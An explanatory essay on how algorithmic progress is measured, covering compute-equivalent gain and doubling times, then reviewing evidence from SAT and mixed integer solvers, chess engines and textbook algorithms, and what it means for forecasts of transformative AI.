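# Evidence on algorithmic progress and how to weigh forecasts of transformative AI

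## What algorithmic progress is and why forecasters measure it

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem. Algorithmic progress is the improvement of such procedures over time, so that a newer one reaches the same result with less computing or a better result with the same computing. Gains from faster or cheaper machines count as hardware progress instead. Researchers have measured algorithmic progress in chess programs, in solvers for logic and scheduling problems, and more recently in language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People who forecast AI follow these measurements because they are relevant to when far more capable systems might appear and how quickly those systems would then improve.

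Sorting a list of names shows how a better algorithm differs from a faster computer. Bubble sort goes through the list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Merge sort cuts the list in half, sorts each half in the same way and merges the two. For n names, bubble sort takes up to about n²/2 comparisons and merge sort about n log₂ n. For a million names, that is 500 billion comparisons for bubble sort and 20 million for merge sort. A computer that makes a billion comparisons a second would need more than eight minutes for bubble sort and a fiftieth of a second for merge sort. Doubling the computer's speed would halve both times, but bubble sort would need a computer 25,000 times as fast to match merge sort on the original one.

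With only a thousand names, the advantage shrinks to a factor of 50. The gain from switching methods is therefore scale-dependent, meaning it changes with the amount of computing involved.

A programmer can work out those counts on paper, but nobody can do this in practice for a modern neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on up to billions of numbers ("parameters") that training adjusts to fit data. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* gives this as the reason AI researchers measure efficiency by results instead. They pick a level of performance on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or texts) and find out how much training compute various models took to reach it. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, count one algorithm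 as twice as good as another if it gets the same benchmark result with half the compute.

The word "algorithm" is slightly misleading here, because better training data can save compute just as a better procedure can. For that reason, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, prefers the term "software progress" in its February 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho and colleagues look only at pre-training, the long first phase in which a language model learns from a large amount of text, and leave out what developers do to the model afterwards. Two published rates may therefore differ only because they cover different things.

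Better chips account for only part of the growth in training compute. Developers have also bought many more chips and trained for longer. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, while the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

### Compute-equivalent gain, effective compute and doubling time

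If one technique adds ten points on a mathematics test and another adds ten on a reading test, a researcher cannot tell from the scores alone which technique matters more. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, translated such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. They measure the performance of a model trained efficiently on an amount of compute C without the technique, and the higher performance of a model with the same C and the technique. They then estimate C′, the compute that a model without the technique would have needed to reach the higher score. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

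One of the cases Davidson and colleagues studied is Toolformer, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, it beat GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that took about 20 times as much compute to train. The gain on those tests was therefore more than 20. Davidson and colleagues could give only a lower bound because they worked from published results and could not train the intermediate models needed for an exact figure.

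Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the gain in the efficiency of training methods since some reference date. If a developer trains a new model with five times last year's compute and methods that are three times as efficient, it should perform as well as a model trained with last year's methods and 15 times last year's compute.

These factors compound over several years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 used roughly 10,000 times as much physical training compute as its GPT-2. If efficiency also tripled every year for four years, that would multiply the increase by about 80, so effective compute would have grown about 800,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications, better methods supply about a third of the total. That share is calculated from the assumed threefold rate, not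 measured by comparing the two models.

Some writers give the factor g by which efficiency grows each year. Others give a doubling time, which is how long it takes for efficiency to double or, equivalently, for the compute needed for a fixed result to halve. The doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln g. Still others give the number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) gained per year, which is log₁₀ g.

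| Growth per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.49× | 20.9 months | 0.17 |
| 2× | 12 months | 0.30 |
| 3× | 7.6 months | 0.48 |
| 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 1.00 |
| 15× | 3.1 months | 1.18 |

It helps to convert estimates of algorithmic progress to the same unit before comparing them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates, stated as a halving every 8 months, 4× a year and 3× a year, which nearly agree once converted.

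When growth in compute and growth in efficiency are combined, their yearly factors multiply, their orders of magnitude add, and the reciprocals of their doubling times add. If compute doubles every 5.2 months and efficiency doubles every 7.6 months, effective compute doubles about every 3.1 months, because 1/5.2 + 1/7.6 ≈ 1/3.1.

An efficiency gain can vary greatly with scale, though everything above treats it as a single number. If bubble sort and merge sort each have a budget of 500,000 comparisons, bubble sort can sort a thousand names, which merge sort could do with about 10,000 comparisons. With the full budget, merge sort could sort some 33,000 names, and bubble sort would need about 1,100 times the budget to do the same. The gain is therefore 50-fold when measured on the task the old method could already do, but 1,100-fold when measured on the larger task the new method makes possible.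 Compute-equivalent gain is the second measure. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* points out that discussions of AI often conflate the two, and that there is little reliable experimental evidence on how much they differ for neural networks.

### How the yardstick changes the apparent rate

Chess is the clearest example. Players and programs have Elo ratings, and only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. If one player is rated d points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). A 100-point lead gives an expected score of 64%, and a 400-point lead gives 91%.

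A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and judges the resulting positions. Each further level of look-ahead multiplies the number of positions. In an example from *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), a game with ten possible moves per turn has 10,000 positions to judge four levels ahead and a million six levels ahead. Real programs skip many moves, and one older estimate is that a sixfold increase in speed adds one more level. Grace (2013), in the survey *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, pointed out that progress therefore looks different depending on the measure. As a program's speed repeatedly doubles, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially, while its Elo rating rises linearly.

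The table below gives rough numbers for that. It uses the sixfold estimate for depth and Thompson and colleagues' finding for strength, which is that a tenfold increase in computing power is associated with about 242 more Elo points.

| Doublings of speed | Positions examined | Extra levels of look-ahead | Elo gain | Expected score against the original program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | 0.4 | 70 | 60% |
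| 2 | 4× | 0.8 | 150 | 70% |
| 5 | 32× | 1.9 | 360 | 89% |
| 10 | 1,024× | 3.9 | 730 | 98% |

If the doublings arrive at regular intervals, people measuring the same program in different ways will reach different conclusions. Someone who counts positions will report explosive growth, someone who tracks Elo will report steady improvement, and someone who keeps playing the program against its original version will conclude that progress has almost stopped.

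The Elo column probably overstates the effect of speed alone, because Thompson and colleagues compared historical programs, and the later ones had better methods as well as faster computers. Grace's figures for the gain from doubling processor speed range from about zero to 60 Elo points. She also reports early experiments in which each extra level of search added less once a program had passed 2,000 points. The straight line is therefore an approximation, and the actual relationship flattens at high ratings.

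Percentages cause similar trouble. Grace notes that machine translation appeared to be slowing when researchers tracked percentage accuracy, but a point gained near 90% arguably improves a translator's usefulness more than a point gained near 30%. Going from 90% to 91% removes a tenth of the remaining mistakes, compared with one in seventy when going from 30% to 31%. She suggests that anyone who wants to know whether self-improving AI would accelerate should measure the output in the same unit as the input, which is a good argument for measuring progress in compute.

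Measuring progress in compute still requires choosing a benchmark and the score that counts as "the same result". *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* describes a check on image-recognition models in which changing the required score changed the estimated halving time by up to a factor of ten. Fitting one statistical model to all the scores avoids having to choose a required score, but it needs a lot of data and assumes a particular mathematical relation between compute and performance, which is unlikely to hold exactly.

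### Two questions for forecasters

Forecasters first want to know when transformative AI might arrive. The term comes from Karnofsky (2016), who used it in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* for AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which later published a note to stress how extreme a change it meant, since other people call much smaller things transformative. The term is defined by the effects of AI, whereas the related terms "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "superintelligence" refer to what a system can do, according to the entry *Transformative AI* on the online forum LessWrong.

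Forecasters define transformative AI differently, and the choice of definition can shift a forecast by years. A system might match people at most mental work and still change little for some time. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that medical AI that equals human diagnosticians in research settings often needs three to five more years to reach widespread use. AI with large gaps in its abilities could also transform the economy before any system qualifies as AGI. Below, transformative AI means AI whose effect on society or the economy would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution, unless an author's narrower definition is given.

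Algorithmic progress affects forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive because it increases effective compute. A forecaster might assume that transformative AI needs 1,000 times the effective compute of today's largest models. If physical compute grows fivefold a year and methods don't change, reaching that level takes 4.3 years. If efficiency also triples every year, it takes about two and a half. Bengio and colleagues estimate that efficiency grows two to six times a year, which would mean a wait of two to three years. The assumed requirement matters more than that whole range. If it were a million instead of 1,000, the wait at the threefold rate would double to about five years.

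Forecasters also measure algorithmic progress to estimate how fast AI would improve once AI systems do the research themselves. This was Grace's reason for studying algorithms. She reasoned that if software minds can rewrite their own software, the speed at which algorithms improve is evidence of how fast an "intelligence explosion" would be. In this feedback loop, better AI produces better AI at an increasing rate. Hardware would contribute to the loop more slowly. Bengio and colleagues estimate that a chip factory takes three to five years to build, whereas a better training method can be used in the next training run.

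Historical trends are much less helpful for forecasting the feedback loop. Forecasting timing requires a rate of improvement under conditions like today's, with human researchers and growing budgets, but forecasting the feedback loop requires estimating how that rate would change if research effort suddenly multiplied, which a trend line alone can't show. Grace herself noted that AI researchers might be more productive and more numerous than human ones, so past rates need not be a strong guide to progress after human-level AI.

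### From a measured rate to a forecast

Most measured rates describe catch-up progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to match something an earlier model could already do. Forecasts of transformative AI concern abilities that no model has yet, and catch-up progress does not always help developers reach those. In distillation, for example, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model reaches a known level of ability with very little compute, but according to the Epoch AI essay, the method depends on the larger model already existing and does not let developers reach higher abilities with the same compute.

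Gains can also be narrow. Davidson and colleagues examined InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on examples of people following instructions and on human preferences. Its compute-equivalent gain was more than 3,900 on following instructions and more than 130 on some other language tests, but on many language tests there was no gain. None of these numbers alone measures how fast AI improved overall. Grace expected measurements to overstate progress, because qualities that are easy to measure may improve faster than those that are hard to measure, especially when developers use the measurements to guide their work. The Epoch AI essay raises the same concern about benchmarks but gives it less weight, arguing that models carry over some of their gains to other tasks.

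Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about how long efficiency can keep improving at its recent rate, particularly after 2030, and that there is hardly any empirical evidence on how AI feeds back into AI research.

Even if we knew that the compute needed for a given benchmark score falls exactly threefold a year, we still would not know how much compute general AI requires, or whether more compute and better versions of current training methods would be enough to produce it. Forecasters have to estimate the compute requirement from other evidence, and as the 1,000-fold example shows, it can matter more than the rate of progress.

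## Solvers, factoring and game programs: records and reruns on equal hardware

Programs that solve logic problems, plan production or play chess are decades older than language models, and some early versions still run. Grace collected records in six fields: Boolean satisfiability, game playing, factoring, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. Her best-known finding is that algorithms contributed 50–100% as much to progress as hardware did. The economist Robin Hanson later proposed an explanation for why the two contributions were so close. Other researchers have since tested the contribution of algorithms more directly by running old and new programs on the same machines.

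### Grace's records, field by field

Grace rarely knew how many people had worked on a problem or for how long, so she mostly recorded results. To separate software from hardware, she subtracted what faster machines had probably contributed from a field's overall improvement. She assumed that developers used up-to-date computers and that hardware improved at its usual rate. She counted the remainder as algorithmic progress, so any error in the hardware estimate carries over to the software estimate.

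Grace's most detailed data concern Boolean satisfiability (SAT). A SAT problem is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, such as "A or B" and "not A or C", and the solver must determine whether any combination of values meets all of them. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations, so trying each one soon becomes impractical as n grows. Organisers of SAT competitions run many solvers on the same problems and publish the times, and she used the results from 2007, 2009 and 2011.

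She found 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in two consecutive competitions and that at least one solver had solved. For each problem, she divided the best time in the later competition by the best time in the earlier one, then averaged the ratios, weighting every problem equally. The average was 0.65, so problems took 35% less time on average after two years, or 19% less per year. Times hardly changed for about 6% of the problems, and a few problems took two to ten times as long as before.

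Solving times fell faster for harder problems. They fell by 9% a year for problems that had at first taken less than a second, 14% for those that had taken one to 100 seconds, and 24% for those that had taken longer. Progress was also faster in the second interval (36% a year) than in the first (13%). The organisers had changed computers for 2011, but Grace doubts that this explains the whole difference.

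Competitions publish their problems and reuse some of them, so developers might have tuned their solvers to the reused ones. Grace checked for this by looking at randomly generated problems, which organisers replace each time. The time to solve a fairly easy one (the 25th percentile) fell by 12% a year, and the time to solve a fairly hard one (the 75th percentile) fell by 29%. She took this as a sign that tuning to known problems had not had a big effect.

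Her summary nonetheless gives SAT progress as 5–15% a year, and her conclusion gives it as around 10%. She does not explain why these figures are lower than the 19% in her table. The table is the better guide because it shows how she calculated the figure. Even 19% may be too low, because solvers sometimes finish a problem unusually fast by luck, and her averaging gives such problems too much weight in the first year, which makes later progress look smaller.

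In chess, the best programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* followed the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings from 1984 to 2018 and found regular progress except for a jump in 2008 equal to about four years of progress. Grace had earlier found that the association moved its tests to much faster computers just when a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. The average program on the list gained 120 points at the same time, so a large part of the jump came from the faster computers.

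Go programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades, where a stone is one extra piece that the weaker player puts on the board at the start as a handicap. In the Ing Challenge, which ran until 2000, the year's best program played strong teenagers who gave it handicap stones. The handicap a program needed to win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not fall at all in another three years. Later ratings come from an online server where programmers could use any computer and tended to use better ones for important tournaments. To estimate hardware's share, Grace used experiments in which programmers ran a single program with increasing amounts of computation. Each doubling added about 100 Elo points, with smaller gains at higher levels, and from this she attributed roughly half of the progress to hardware.

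Factoring a number means finding the primes that multiply to give it. The record grew from around 20 digits in the 1970s to 222, or 5.5 digits a year. But over the two decades after 1990, the computing used for each record also rose about ten-thousandfold, measured in years of a standard processor's time. Longer numbers take more work to factor, so estimating the algorithms' share of the progress requires knowing how much computing the old methods would have used on them. Grace found no satisfactory way to work that out, so her factoring data give no such estimate.

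For physics, Grace relied on a 2004 report that argued for funding large-scale simulation. Its chart of fusion simulations shows software contributing about as much as hardware. According to the report, faster computers sped up one kind of magnetic simulation a thousandfold between 1970 and 1995, and better algorithms sped it up by another factor of ten million. Grace points out that the report's examples were probably chosen because they showed a lot of progress.

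Operations research produced the fastest steady progress. Linear programming finds the best plan when the goal and the limits are all weighted sums of the quantities to be chosen, for instance the most profitable mix of products from a fixed stock of materials. In mixed integer programming (MIP), some of those quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of warehouses to open. Solvers split a MIP problem into branches, calculate the best result each branch could give, and discard branches that cannot beat the best plan found so far.

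Robert Bixby, one of the developers of the MIP solver Gurobi, compared the 1991 to 2007 releases of CPLEX, an older solver. He ran them on 1,852 real-world problems, apparently on one computer, and found that speed roughly doubled every year. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports almost the same rate, a doubling every 13 months, for 21 years of CPLEX and Gurobi on 1,892 problems.

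### How well the records support "50–100%"

Grace does not state the scale on which she compares gains from algorithms and hardware. Counting doublings is the natural choice for speeds. The table does this on the assumption that hardware speed doubles every two years, except for Go and physics, where it gives Grace's own estimates.

| Field | Progress | Hardware | Algorithms' gain relative to hardware's |
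|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, repeated problems | 35% less time after two years | Same machines until 2011 | About 60% |
| Chess | 50 Elo points a year | Changed over time | Two thirds or more |
| Go | One stone a year | Changed, often without a record | About 100% |
| Factoring | 5.5 digits a year | Far more processor time | Unknown |
| MIP | Speed doubled every year | Apparently one machine | About 200% |
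| Physics simulations | Varied | Separate line on the chart | About 100%, in favourable examples |

The SAT results only just support the headline claim. The figure falls to about 40% for 2007–2009, when the competition machines stayed the same, and Grace's summary rate of 5–15% a year would put it between 15% and 47%. Faster hardware growth would lower all these numbers.

The chess result depends almost entirely on how many Elo points a doubling of processor speed adds. At 60 points, the top of Grace's range, hardware contributes 30 of the 50 points gained each year and software contributes 20, or two thirds as much as hardware, as shown in the table. At 30 points, software contributes more than twice as much as hardware, and at zero it contributes the entire gain. Grace calls these estimates very noisy. They are consistent with her headline finding but do little to confirm it.

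Mixed integer programming lies well above the headline range. The evidence on factoring doesn't support any ratio, and neither does the evidence on machine learning, for which Grace had only accuracy scores. The range is a reasonable rough summary of very uneven evidence, but it is not a measured constant.

Thompson and colleagues used a different method and found that growth in computing power explains 49–94% of the improvement in performance in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. If better algorithms account for the rest, they contributed between 6% and about 100% as much as computing did. The top of that range agrees with Grace's, but the bottom is far lower. Neither end is precise, because computing power and algorithms improved over the same years.

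Grace also worried about how fields and problems come to a researcher's attention, because people are more likely to report on an algorithm that has improved a great deal, especially if they want funding for it. She therefore trusts competitions more than retrospective comparisons, and problems chosen early more than problems chosen once the progress was known. MIP is an example of a problem chosen late, since it attracted attention because its solvers had become so much faster.

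SAT solvers show how large this effect can be. João Marques-Silva, a SAT researcher, selected a handful of problems to illustrate how fast solvers had improved. One took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, a 16,000-fold gain. By comparison, the repeated competition problems took 35% less time over a similar interval. Which computers he used is unclear, but hardware could explain only a tiny part of the difference. Grace still finds such examples somewhat useful because they indicate how fast progress can be at the high end.

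Selection can also favor fields with slow progress. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, a post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, recommends chess partly for its unusually long history, and one commenter replied that a long history implies unusually slow progress. If programs go from useless to superhuman within a few years, there are no decades of ratings to study. Long records of steady improvement may therefore be a poor guide to fields where progress was sudden.

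### SAT solvers on old and new computers

Grace suggested obtaining historical programs and running them on modern hardware. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran 20-year-old SAT solvers on a new computer and new solvers on a 20-year-old one.

The solvers of the early 1990s worked by backtracking: they assigned a value to one variable, derived what followed, and tried the other value if they reached a contradiction. In the late 1990s, developers added clause learning. After a contradiction, the solver works out which assignments caused it and adds a condition that forbids that combination, so it doesn't reach the same dead end elsewhere. Most solvers still work this way, with many refinements. All six solvers in the main comparison, including the old ones, used clause learning, so the experiment measures the refinements and leaves out most of the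 gain from introducing clause learning.

The old computer was a 1999 Pentium III running at 467 MHz, and the new one was a 2019 server with a Xeon processor. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 MB of memory for each of 200 problems. The table gives the number of problems solved.

| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
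| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

New solvers on the old machine solved 94 problems on average, while old solvers on the new machine solved 80. The two groups tied at 124 when a problem counted if at least one solver in the group solved it. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had been at least as important as hardware.

The other combinations show why it is hard to divide the credit between hardware and software. Old solvers on the old machine solved 53 problems on average, and new solvers on the new machine solved 191. New hardware alone adds 27 problems and new software alone adds 41, so if the gains were independent, both together would give about 121. The remaining 70 problems need both the new solvers and the new machine. Software therefore gets credit for 111 of the extra problems if the hardware is upgraded first,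 but only 41 if the software is upgraded first.

Developers also seem to have adapted their solvers to the machines they had. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 competition, was the best of the six on the new computer but well behind Glucose and CaDiCaL on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspected that its data structures and strong tuning towards modern hardware were responsible, but had no firm explanation. At the other extreme, Grasp solved only three more problems on hardware 20 years newer.

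The choice of problems limits what these counts can show. Fichte and colleagues rejected one older collection because modern solvers finished nearly all of it within a second, and they did not use recent competition problems because some were too large for the old computer. Their final set, taken from competitions in 2009 and 2012, leaves out the very large problems that require both modern software and modern memory.

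*The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) raised a more serious objection and called the experiment "bogus". Fichte and colleagues had not checked whether the solvers' answers were correct, and some were wrong. Both zChaff and Grasp reported that a problem with no solution had one, and zChaff did so within a tenth of a second. Biere and colleagues found further disagreements in both groups and wrote that accounting for them makes new solvers on old hardware look much better. The errors undermine the tie at 124 but strengthen the conclusion that algorithms contributed at least as much as hardware. According to Biere and colleagues, Fichte's team promised to deal with the problem in an extended version.

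Some prominent SAT researchers had claimed that there had been no major breakthrough in performance for almost two decades. To test this, Biere and colleagues collected the winners of competitions from 2002 to 2022, together with the 1992 winner and Grasp, and repaired the old code so that it would compile and give correct answers on a modern system. They ran all 24 solvers on computers from 2016, giving each solver up to 5,000 seconds per problem on 2,000 problems from six competitions.

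Newer solvers generally solved more problems on all six sets. In most years the improvement was small, with a larger jump every three to five years. One jump came around 2006, after developers had begun to simplify problems before the search. Another came between 2016 and 2019, depending on the problem set, and Biere and colleagues attribute it to a combination of techniques. Grace had data from too few competitions to see this pattern.

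The solvers also ranked in much the same order on problems from 2011, which the organisers chose long before the latest solvers existed, so the lead of recent solvers is not explained by recent competitions choosing problems that suit them. Tuning is harder to rule out, because developers test new solvers on problems from past competitions. In the rerun, the 2022 winner did better than the 2021 winner on the 2021 problems, which its developers could have used for testing. On the 2022 problems, which neither team had seen, the 2021 winner ranked first. This suggests that some of the small year-to-year gains come from familiarity with old problems, but familiarity cannot explain the gap between solvers 20 years apart, which appears on every problem set.

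Biere and colleagues acknowledge that they all take part in the competitions as developers or organisers, and so have an interest in showing progress. They also mention less favourable results from other researchers. One group used the winners of 2016–2020 inside a program that calls the solver repeatedly on slightly changed problems, and for most families of problems found no improvement over MiniSat, a solver from the 2000s. In another such use, the newer CaDiCaL was far better than MiniSat. The competition results therefore do not carry over to every application. The museum's tests also all ran on one type of computer, so they don't show how the gains compare with those from hardware.

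### Linear and mixed integer solvers

*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared the fastest of several leading solvers from around 2001 with the fastest of several from 2020 on each problem. Hardware became about 20 times faster over that period. Algorithms became about nine times faster for linear programming and about 50 times faster for mixed-integer programming, so the combined speed-ups were about 180-fold and 1,000-fold.

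They measured the hardware factor by running the same old software on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on a modern desktop computer. On 33 linear problems, the average speedup was 21 times, ranging from 16 to 47. A second test, using a part of CPLEX that had hardly changed in 20 years, showed an average speedup of 20 times, but this fell by half when they kept the modern machine busy with other work.

Counted in doublings, algorithms contributed about 73% as much as hardware in linear programming and 130% as much in MIP. The first figure is within Grace's range and the second is above it. Both figures define hardware progress as the gain to an old, unmodified program. Modern processors have several cores, new instructions and much more memory, but old programs cannot use most of these. When developers rewrite a solver to use them, the gain is counted as algorithmic progress, although it would not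 exist without the hardware.

Estimates of hardware progress depend heavily on how it is defined. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a 780,000-fold gain from MIP software between 1991 and 2015 and an overall hardware gain of about 570,000-fold between 1993 and 2015. On those figures, the two contributed almost equally. But Koch and colleagues measured only a 20-fold hardware gain over a period of similar length. Anyone who subtracts the general growth of computing from a program's improvement, as Grace did, may be subtracting hardware that the program never used.

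The software figures vary just as much. A 50-fold gain over 19 years is a doubling about every 3.4 years, slower than the yearly doubling in Grace's survey. The main reason for the difference seems to be how researchers calculate the average, though MIP research might also have slowed down. Koch and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Lodi of the same CPLEX versions that Grace discusses, from 1991 and 2007. On 1,734 problems, Lodi found an average speed-up of 67.9 times, a doubling every 2.6 years, whereas doubling every year over those 16 years would have given a speed-up of about 65,000 times.

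Part of the explanation is that the old version failed on most problems. On the same hardware, with a limit of 30,000 seconds (a little over eight hours), the 1991 version solved 15% of 1,852 problems and the 2007 version solved 67%. If an old solver would need 30 days for a problem and the new one needs a minute, the true speed-up is 43,200-fold. If the old solver is stopped at the limit and its time recorded as 30,000 seconds, the measured speed-up is 500-fold. Grace's figure comes from multiplying the gains between successive versions shown in a chart. Successive versions differ less, so the time limit hides less of each gain. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* also cautions that its 13-month doubling time is sensitive to the maximum search time.

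Koch and colleagues point out that researchers can make the measured speed-up as large as they like by adding problems the old solvers cannot finish and letting those solvers run longer. They therefore reported such problems separately. A standard MIP collection contains 149 problems that no old solver finished within 24 hours, even on the modern computer, while the new solvers finished many of them in seconds. The 50-fold average excludes these problems, so it considerably understates the progress.

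Speed-ups vary enormously between problems. In nine examples where Koch and colleagues changed both the computer and the software, they ranged from 33-fold to almost 44,000-fold. In the largest, the old solver examined 28,354 branches in about 32 hours, while the new one needed a single branch and less than three seconds. A typical problem is unsolvable at first, and the first solution nearly always comes from better algorithms. Algorithms and hardware then both speed it up until it is easy, after which most further gains come from hardware alone. Algorithms will therefore look much less important in a collection of easy problems than in a collection of problems near the limit of what can be solved.

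Koch and colleagues also list reasons why their figures might be too high or too low. Difficult problems are more likely to enter a collection than easy ones, but companies seldom write down problems that no current solver can handle, which keeps the very hardest out. Developers have also tuned recent solvers to the standard collections, which makes those solvers look better than they are.

Progress in MIP can also lag behind the mathematics. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reproduces a chart by Bixby showing an almost tenfold speed-up from a single new version of the software. Its developers had added cutting planes, extra constraints that rule out fractional plans without excluding any whole-number plan. The chart labels this jump "Mining Theoretical Backlog" because the developers were catching up with ideas that mathematicians already had. A record of software versions therefore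 shows when developers made a method work in practice, which can be long after its discovery.

More recent work mostly describes new solvers and does not repeat this experiment. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), algorithms and hardware together have made MIP solvers a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s. The thousandfold total from Koch and colleagues is at the bottom of that range. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* reports that several solvers launched since 2019 by Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, now rank among the best on standard tests. These rankings compare current solvers with one another, so they do not measure the rate of progress.

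Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most AI models, may soon make the split between software and hardware even less clear. No leading solver used them in 2020, as far as Koch and colleagues knew. GPUs work best on dense tables of numbers, but the tables in these problems are almost entirely zeros. Researchers have since written linear programming methods for GPUs, including *cuPDLPx* (2025). A comparison on an older computer without a suitable GPU would not show the benefit of these methods, and a new GPU would not speed up a solver from 2001.

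### Chess engines at different computing budgets

In his post, Christiano offered prizes of $1,000 to $10,000 for experiments to measure how much of the progress in chess programs came from this kind of adaptation to bigger computers. If most of it did, a modern program limited to an old computer's computing power would play little better than the programs of that time.

The first results came from Hippke, a LessWrong user who had already slowed modern engines down. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports that Stockfish 8, rated 3,400 under tournament conditions, still reached about 3,000 with the computing power of a 1997 desktop PC. That year, IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Hippke estimates that Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 PC, which suggests its methods did not need modern hardware to be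 useful.

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) tested how much extra computing old chess engines need to match newer ones. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing as Stockfish 13, from 2021, to play equally well. Good desktop processors became about eight times faster over the same period. Software therefore contributed about five doublings in eight years, and hardware about three.

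The same experiment gives a different split when measured in Elo points. Eight times as much computing improved Stockfish 3 by 189 points. The two versions are 379 points apart on a public rating list that includes many engines, so hardware explains half the difference. They are 631 points apart in the Stockfish team's own tests, so hardware explains only 30%. Hippke considers the larger gap inflated, because those tests match new versions against old ones, which exaggerates the gains. He ran the experiment only at fast time controls, so the 32-fold factor may not hold for longer games.

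Comparing engines further apart in age was harder, because Rebel 6, a leading engine of the 1990s, lost so often to Stockfish 13 that Hippke needed 1,911 games to measure the difference. Rebel drew 18 and won none, which puts it about 941 points behind on equal hardware. Hippke's result implies that Rebel's rating rose from 2,415 on a 1990s PC to about 2,689 on the modern machine, a gain of only 274 points from roughly 200 times the computing power. The relation that Thompson and colleagues found across historical programs would have predicted a gain of about 560, which supports the suspicion that the relation includes some of the effect of better software.

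The gap between Rebel on its original hardware and Stockfish 13 on a modern PC is 1,215 Elo points, of which Hippke attributes 23% to hardware and 77% to software. The two contributions are much closer when measured in doublings of computing. Rebel needed about 800 times as much computing as Stockfish 13 for an even match, or 9.6 doublings, while the 200-fold hardware gain amounts to 7.6. Hardware's contribution looks smaller in Elo because an old engine gains less from each further doubling. For the same reason, Hippke warns against quoting a fixed percentage. Software's share of the Elo gain was about half over ten years but more than three quarters over 25.

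In these experiments, the newer chess engines were far stronger even on small computing budgets, so engines did not improve mainly by adapting to bigger computers. Their advantage may vary with the budget, though, and one comparison suggests that it grows a great deal as the budget increases.

In *tests of stockfish1.9.1 against new stockfish with a single core*, a thread on a computer chess forum, John Kominek worked out how many positions Stockfish 17.1 has to examine per move to match the much older version 1.9.1. The new version needed about 8,000 positions to match the old one examining about four million, a ratio of roughly 500, and about 33,000 to match it examining 256 million, a ratio of roughly 8,000. The new engine's advantage therefore grew about 16-fold when the old engine examined 64 times as many positions.

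Kominek's figures are rough. He inferred part of the comparison from search depth rather than from matches, and he counted positions, which the two engines may take different amounts of time to examine. Still, a 16-fold change is large, and it would mean that the gain depends on scale, as merge sort's gain over bubble sort does. If the result holds up, a programmer who tested the new engine's methods only on small searches would have greatly underestimated how much they help on large ones.

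## Improvements counted across textbook algorithms

Solvers and chess engines are only a handful of programs, and they weren't chosen for being typical of algorithms in general, but people have generalised from them. In 2010, a council of scientists advising the US president wrote that in many areas better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, objected that the council's evidence came only from linear solvers. An earlier draft of their study, *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, describes the example behind the council's claim, a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 in that speedup, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

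To find out how common such gains are, Sherry and Thompson sampled algorithms from textbooks rather than picking known successes. They compared course lists from 20 leading universities to choose 11 subfields of computer science, including cryptography, databases and bioinformatics. For each subfield they took one prominent textbook per decade since the 1960s, where one existed, which gave them 57 books. They grouped algorithms that solve the same problem into families. Merge sort and bubble sort, for example, both belong to the comparison-sorting family. They kept the families that the textbooks discussed and used more than 1,137 research papers to trace the history of 113 of them, which contain eight algorithms each on average.

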